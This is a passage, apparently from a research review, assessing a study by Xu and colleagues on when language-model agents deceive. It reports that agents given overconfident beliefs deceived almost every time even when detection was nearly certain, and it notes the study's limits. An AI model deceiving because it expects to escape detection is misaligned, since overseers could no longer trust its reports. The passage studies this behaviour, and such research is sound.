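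These results depend on strong assumptions. Xu and colleagues model a single agent in a fixed environment, so nobody else learns or retaliates. The limits on the agent's beliefs also stay fixed, however much evidence it collects. Without those limits, an agent that kept deceiving would eventually learn the true risk and stop.

Xu and colleagues tested the model on six families of language models, using the same payoffs. Each agent made 50 choices and could see its last ten results. Agents with overconfident beliefs deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, while pessimistic agents almost never did. But the researchers had written these beliefs into the agents' instructions, so the experiment shows that models can hold on to such beliefs despite repeated failures, but not that ordinary training would produce them.
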